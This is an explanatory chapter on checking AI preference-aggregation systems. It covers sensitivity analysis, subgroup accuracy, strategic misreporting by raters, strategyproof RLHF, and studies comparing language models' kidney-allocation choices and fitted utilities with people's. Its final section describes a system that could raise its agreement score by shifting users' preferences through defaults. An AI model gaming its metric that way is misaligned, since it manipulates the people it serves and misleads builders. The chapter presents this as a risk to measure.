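In a sensitivity analysis, the builder changes one part of the system at a time and checks whether the decision changes. The user's eight lunches gave an estimated price of €1.50 per health point. The salad has three more health points than the pizza and costs €3 more, so it ranks above the pizza at any price over €1 per point. The estimate could therefore fall by almost a third without changing the decision. But with one fewer salad in her record, the estimate would have been €1, and the two dishes would have tied.

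A wrong decision matters only in proportion to how much the user loses by it. If a health point is really worth €0.90 to her, ordering the salad leaves her worse off by the equivalent of 30 cents. The builder should therefore run the system on a realistic sample of menus and record how much she would lose on each, as well as how often the order changes.

If the builder changes the units, adjusts the weights to match and gets a different order, the program contains a mistake. Exchange rates make such mistakes easier to spot than weights do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents who care about money, the environment and inequality. Their choices show how much money one unit of environmental benefit is worth to them, and multiplying all three weights by the same number leaves these rates unchanged. The paper summarises the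 rates by their medians, because a model that gives money almost no weight produces an enormous rate. If a health point is worth €1, €1.50 and €20 in three equally plausible models, the median is €1.50 and the mean is €7.50.

Changing the aggregation rule can legitimately change the decision. For Ann, Ben and Cleo, the salad had the highest sum of utilities, the pizza had the highest product and the soup had the highest minimum. More data about them would not settle which rule is right. The builder would be wrong to report one of these dishes as "what the group wants" without saying who chose the rule and what the other rules would have selected.

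### Agreement for each group

Suppose the assistant's orders match the choices of 90% of the 90 colleagues who eat everything, but only 40% of the 10 who have dietary restrictions. The overall match rate is 85%, which hides the failure in the smaller group. The builder should report the match rate for each group and the number of people in it. With one answer from each of the 10 people with restrictions, a 95% confidence interval for their group runs from about 12% to 74%. Asking the same 10 people more questions would show how well the assistant serves them, but not how well it would serve others with restrictions.

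A builder who doesn't know in advance which groups to look at can calculate the result for each individual and examine the people who do worst. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this for 2,387 people in the Community Alignment data on chatbot replies, measuring how much each person would gain compared with a system that chose replies at random. Maximising total welfare, ordinary RLHF and following a randomly drawn person each left some people worse off than random replies would. Setting a minimum for everyone removed these losses but lowered the average gain, mainly because of a few people whose minimum was hard to satisfy.

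These gains and losses are estimated from weights fitted to each person's choices, not from asking people how satisfied they were. Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights hardly improved predictions on the same collection, so some of the apparent losses may reflect errors in the weights. A builder should interview the people at the bottom of the list before redesigning the system for them.

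The people who answered may also differ from the people affected. Suppose half of the canteen's diners work in the office and half in the warehouse, but 80% of the answers come from the office. If 60% of office staff and 20% of warehouse staff support a new salad bar, support is 52% in the raw answers but 40% when the two workplaces are weighted equally.

Reweighting can't represent groups in which nobody answered, such as visitors, and it assumes that the warehouse staff who answered resemble those who didn't. The same problem affects chatbots. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that developers who pool anonymous ratings already decide how much each person counts when they choose the raters.

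### Whether people gain by misreporting

Once people know how a system uses their answers, some of them may try to steer it. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no ordinary voting rule fully prevents this. The theorem covers any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, accepts every combination of rankings, and allows at least three options to win. Under such a rule, either one person always gets her favourite among the possible winners, or in some situations somebody can get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking.

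The theorem does not establish how often such situations occur or how much people could gain by lying. It also does not cover every case. With two options, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. Taking the median also gives nobody a reason to lie when people are choosing a number, such as a spending limit, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own favourite.

Systems that add up strengths of preference are especially easy to manipulate. In the earlier example of Ann and Ben's two decisions, a spicy dish was worth 4 to Ann and −2 to Ben, and a fresh one was worth 1 to each. If Ben claims that spicy food is worth −5 to him, the sum falls from 2 to −1 and the assistant switches to mild dishes. The table shows each person's true average gain per decision, compared with tossing a coin.

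| Method | Spicy dish chosen | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the sum, Ben honest | Always | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| Maximise the sum, Ben exaggerates | Never | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Follow a randomly drawn person | Half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When Ben exaggerates, he gains 1.00 and Ann loses 2.00. He has no reason to exaggerate under the rule in the last row, because the assistant uses only the direction of his preference, and only when it draws his name. Economists call such a rule strategyproof and call this one a random dictatorship. Here it loses half of the total gain that honest reports would have made possible.

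Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from a random dictatorship has no upper limit. The loss is greatest when a few people feel strongly and almost everyone else slightly prefers the opposite. If 99 people slightly prefer peanut noodles and one is allergic, the assistant will order the noodles 99% of the time. In the four datasets they examined, on kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies, the loss was limited because preferences did not follow this pattern.

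Their paper also identifies a voting rule implicit in RLHF. Suppose people's utilities are weighted sums of known features, the training questions resemble those the system will be asked, and the system chooses each reply with the probability that the fitted model gives it. Its average effect on everyone is then the same as if it picked a random rater for each question and followed that rater's answer. If raters always choose the reply they prefer, nobody can gain by misreporting. Real raters are less consistent, so the result holds only approximately for them. It doesn't cover a chatbot trained to always give the highest-scoring reply.

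*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies raters who manipulate the comparisons. A training method is strategyproof in this sense if no rater can expect to get a system she likes better by answering as though she had different preferences, whatever the other raters do. A weaker version allows her to gain up to a small amount, ε. The definition covers a rater who keeps up false preferences throughout, but not one who reviews her finished answers and reverses a few. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, the paper's remedy is approximately strategyproof and uses the median of weights estimated separately for each rater. It assumes that the raters represent the population, so it does not remove the need to compare the people asked with the people affected.

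To test whether people could gain by exaggerating, a builder can replace one person's weights with exaggerated ones, run the aggregation again and check whether the new result is better by her original weights. This doesn't require catching anyone lying. If many people could gain a lot this way, the builder should use an aggregation rule that is less sensitive to exaggeration or ask questions whose answers are harder to inflate.

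### Putting the same kidney cases to language models

The most direct check is to give the system choices that people have already faced and compare its answers with theirs. *Who Gets the Kidney?* does this for nine language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all of which have newer successors. It uses 14 scenarios from McElfresh and colleagues' work on indecision, each describing two patients by age, drinks per day and number of dependants. The patients differ in only one feature in nine of the scenarios and in more than one in the other five. Each model answered the whole series 60 times.

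The models usually agreed with the majority of people when the patients differed only in age or drinking, but not when they differed only in number of dependants. Most people favoured the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a patient with one dependant over an otherwise identical patient with two in 92% of its answers when neither drank, and in 82% when both had two drinks a day.

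A second experiment tested priorities between features using eight types of patient, who were young or old, drank rarely or often, and were healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The researchers put all 28 pairs to 289 people and to each model. People generally gave age priority over drinking, and many models did the reverse. The two DeepSeek models favoured younger patients regardless of drinking or health, which is close to following a strict priority order. People were more flexible and sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank often and had had cancer. A builder who tested only one feature at a time would have missed most of these differences.

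The models also varied their answers much less than people did. About 17% of people's answers went against the majority's choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it in most scenarios and the models rarely did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

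It is less obvious that a system should copy this variety. If 60% of people favour patient A over patient B, a system that always chooses A matches the majority but disagrees with the other 40%. Choosing B in 40% of cases would reproduce the overall split, but some of that split comes from people who would answer differently if asked again, and few patients would want a hospital to imitate that inconsistency. The researchers suggest showing doctors several plausible recommendations with their frequencies, so that doctors can see the disagreement without the system choosing at random.

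They also tried to make the models predict individual people's choices. McElfresh and colleagues' data contain 40 choices from each of 132 people. In one test, the prompt included 20 of a person's choices and the model predicted the other 20. In another, the researchers fine-tuned models on 30 choices from each person (3,960 in total) and tested them on the other 10. The table shows some of the results without coin flips.

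| Model | Choices it learned from | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 of the person's own, in the prompt | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 of the person's own, in the prompt | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Small neural network | 20 of the person's own | – | 82.4% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 3,960 from everyone, by fine-tuning | 58.0% | 76.7% |
| Small neural network | 3,960 from everyone | – | 76.6% |

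Twenty choices contain enough information to predict a person well, since a small network trained only on them was right 82% of the time. The same examples helped the language models only a little. Fine-tuning helped much more, but the best fine-tuned language model only matched a small network trained on the same data. The personal networks also did better than any model trained on everyone, although the two tests used different choices. A model of each person therefore seems worth building for kidney allocation, unlike for chatbot replies.

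Fine-tuning also made the models flip coins, but mostly in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. A system can therefore have about the right overall rate of indecision and still fail to recognise difficult cases.

The comparison depends on the order in which the patients are described. Describing patient B before patient A changed which patient Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred in 5 of the 14 scenarios, but changed none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences. Nearly all such changes involved patients with different numbers of dependants, so the models' departures from people's judgments about dependants were unstable.

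### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

A builder can also fit a utility function to the system's own choices and compare it with people's. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did the first step for 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked each model which of two it preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks the first option appears indifferent.

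The utility of each outcome x in their model has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This resembles the Bradley–Terry model but lets some outcomes have more variable utilities than others. The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, and when asked open questions, these models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models have coherent value systems.

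Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of N lives in each country with the formula a ln N + b, and found that GPT-4o's choices implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such ratios are sensitive to the slope a. If two countries' curves both have a slope of 1 and one is 2.3 units higher, the implied exchange rate is e^2.3, or about 10 to 1. With the same gap, a slope of 0.5 gives about 100 to 1, and a slope of 2 gives about 3 to 1. A builder should therefore check such a ratio by asking the model about the trade itself. Its answers might well conflict with the ratio, since Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny such a preference when asked outright.

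They also trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which language models played citizens with profiles from the US census. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that fine-tuning can move a model towards a chosen target, but not that the target represents Americans.

### Whether fitted utilities survive new wording and contexts

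Results from later studies are mixed. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to compare 15 countries on six traits in five contexts, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. They then reworded the instructions without changing their meaning and repeated all 63,000 questions. Rewording changed the model's preferences far less than switching the context. A utility function fitted to neutral questions may therefore still apply when the questions are reworded, but misdescribe what the model does when it writes a news article.

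Changing what a description emphasises can have a much larger effect, even when the descriptions are logically equivalent. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) presented 82 models with a vote in which individual and group interests conflicted. Option B received 4.3% of answers when the description stressed the risk to the individual, and 68.8% when an equivalent description stressed cooperation. The size of the effect may be unusual, because the paper tested only one scenario and the researchers designed the contrast. Even so, the result shows that testing a system with a single description of each choice is not enough.

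*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values that models expressed in short answers and those in long ones. A multiple-choice test would therefore be a poor check on an assistant that writes long replies. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether utilities fitted to models' choices affect how well the models work. The choices formed coherent rankings, but the utilities did not produce detectable changes in quality, as cues in the instructions did. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether a model's agreement with a culture is stable and extends from a few issues to others, and found significant limitations in survey-based methods.

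In some systems, a language model reads a user's description of her tastes and answers further questions on her behalf. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) checks whether such answers fit a single set of values in dollars. For example, if the model values the salad at $2 more than the pizza and the pizza at $1 more than the soup, it should value the salad at $3 more than the soup. A model that fails this check has no stable set of prices for an assistant to use. Even consistent prices may be nothing like the user's, so the builder still has to ask her.

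### When to estimate again

A model that passes every check can later become outdated. Tzeng and Dignum argue that AI systems should not treat values as fixed, because values change with experience and society. As people become more concerned about the environment, for instance, a system may have to give sustainability more weight. But Tzeng and Dignum point out that people also make short-term compromises without changing their values. A user who orders the cheapest dish every day in the week before payday may care as much about health as before.

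The builder can keep comparing the model's predictions with the user's new choices. Suppose the assistant normally predicts 80% of her choices correctly but gets only 12 of the last 20 right. If nothing had changed, a result this poor would occur about 3% of the time, so the assistant should ask her what has changed before it refits her weights. Running this test after every lunch would produce many more false alarms than running it after every twentieth.

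Some events justify a new estimate before any errors appear. A new menu may offer choices unlike those in the data, and staff turnover changes whose judgments the group model should represent. When a developer replaces the underlying language model or edits its instructions, the system's behaviour may change even though the users' priorities have not. The builder should then repeat the comparison with people's choices, using the answers already collected, without changing the users' weights.

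### When the system has influenced the answers

New choices are good evidence only if the system did not help produce them. Suppose the assistant wrongly concludes that its user cares mostly about price, so it orders her pizza every day unless she objects. She rarely objects, and the builder takes this as confirmation that the conclusion was right.

The strength of this evidence depends on what she would have done if the model were wrong. Suppose she would accept the pizza 90% of the time if she preferred it and 70% of the time if she didn't, because objecting is a nuisance. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds that she prefers pizza by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and ten independent acceptances multiply them by about 12. If she chose from a plain menu, she might take the pizza 90% of the time if she preferred it and only 30% of the time if she didn't, so ten such choices would multiply the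 odds by about 59,000. A builder who treats accepted defaults as free choices greatly overstates the evidence. Habit weakens the evidence further, because it makes each acceptance less independent of the last.

After six months of pizza, she may have come to prefer it. Her answer is then accurate, but it doesn't show that the original estimate was right or that the assistant served her well in the meantime. If developers judge a system by how often users agree with it, the system could improve its score by changing their preferences. *Who Gets the Kidney?* raises a similar concern about medical advice, where a model that rarely expresses doubt may push doctors towards firm decisions when they would otherwise have hesitated.

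The builder can collect some evidence that the system has not influenced by saving answers people gave before it was introduced and by asking users for their choice before showing them a recommendation. The best evidence comes from a comparison group. Suppose the builder randomly gives the assistant to half of the colleagues. Over six months, the share who prefer pizza rises from 40% to 60% among those with the assistant and from 40% to 45% among those who order for themselves. The assistant then accounts for about 15 of the 20 percentage points by which the share rose in its group. The builder can show users this figure and ask whether they want the assistant to follow their earlier priorities or their present ones.
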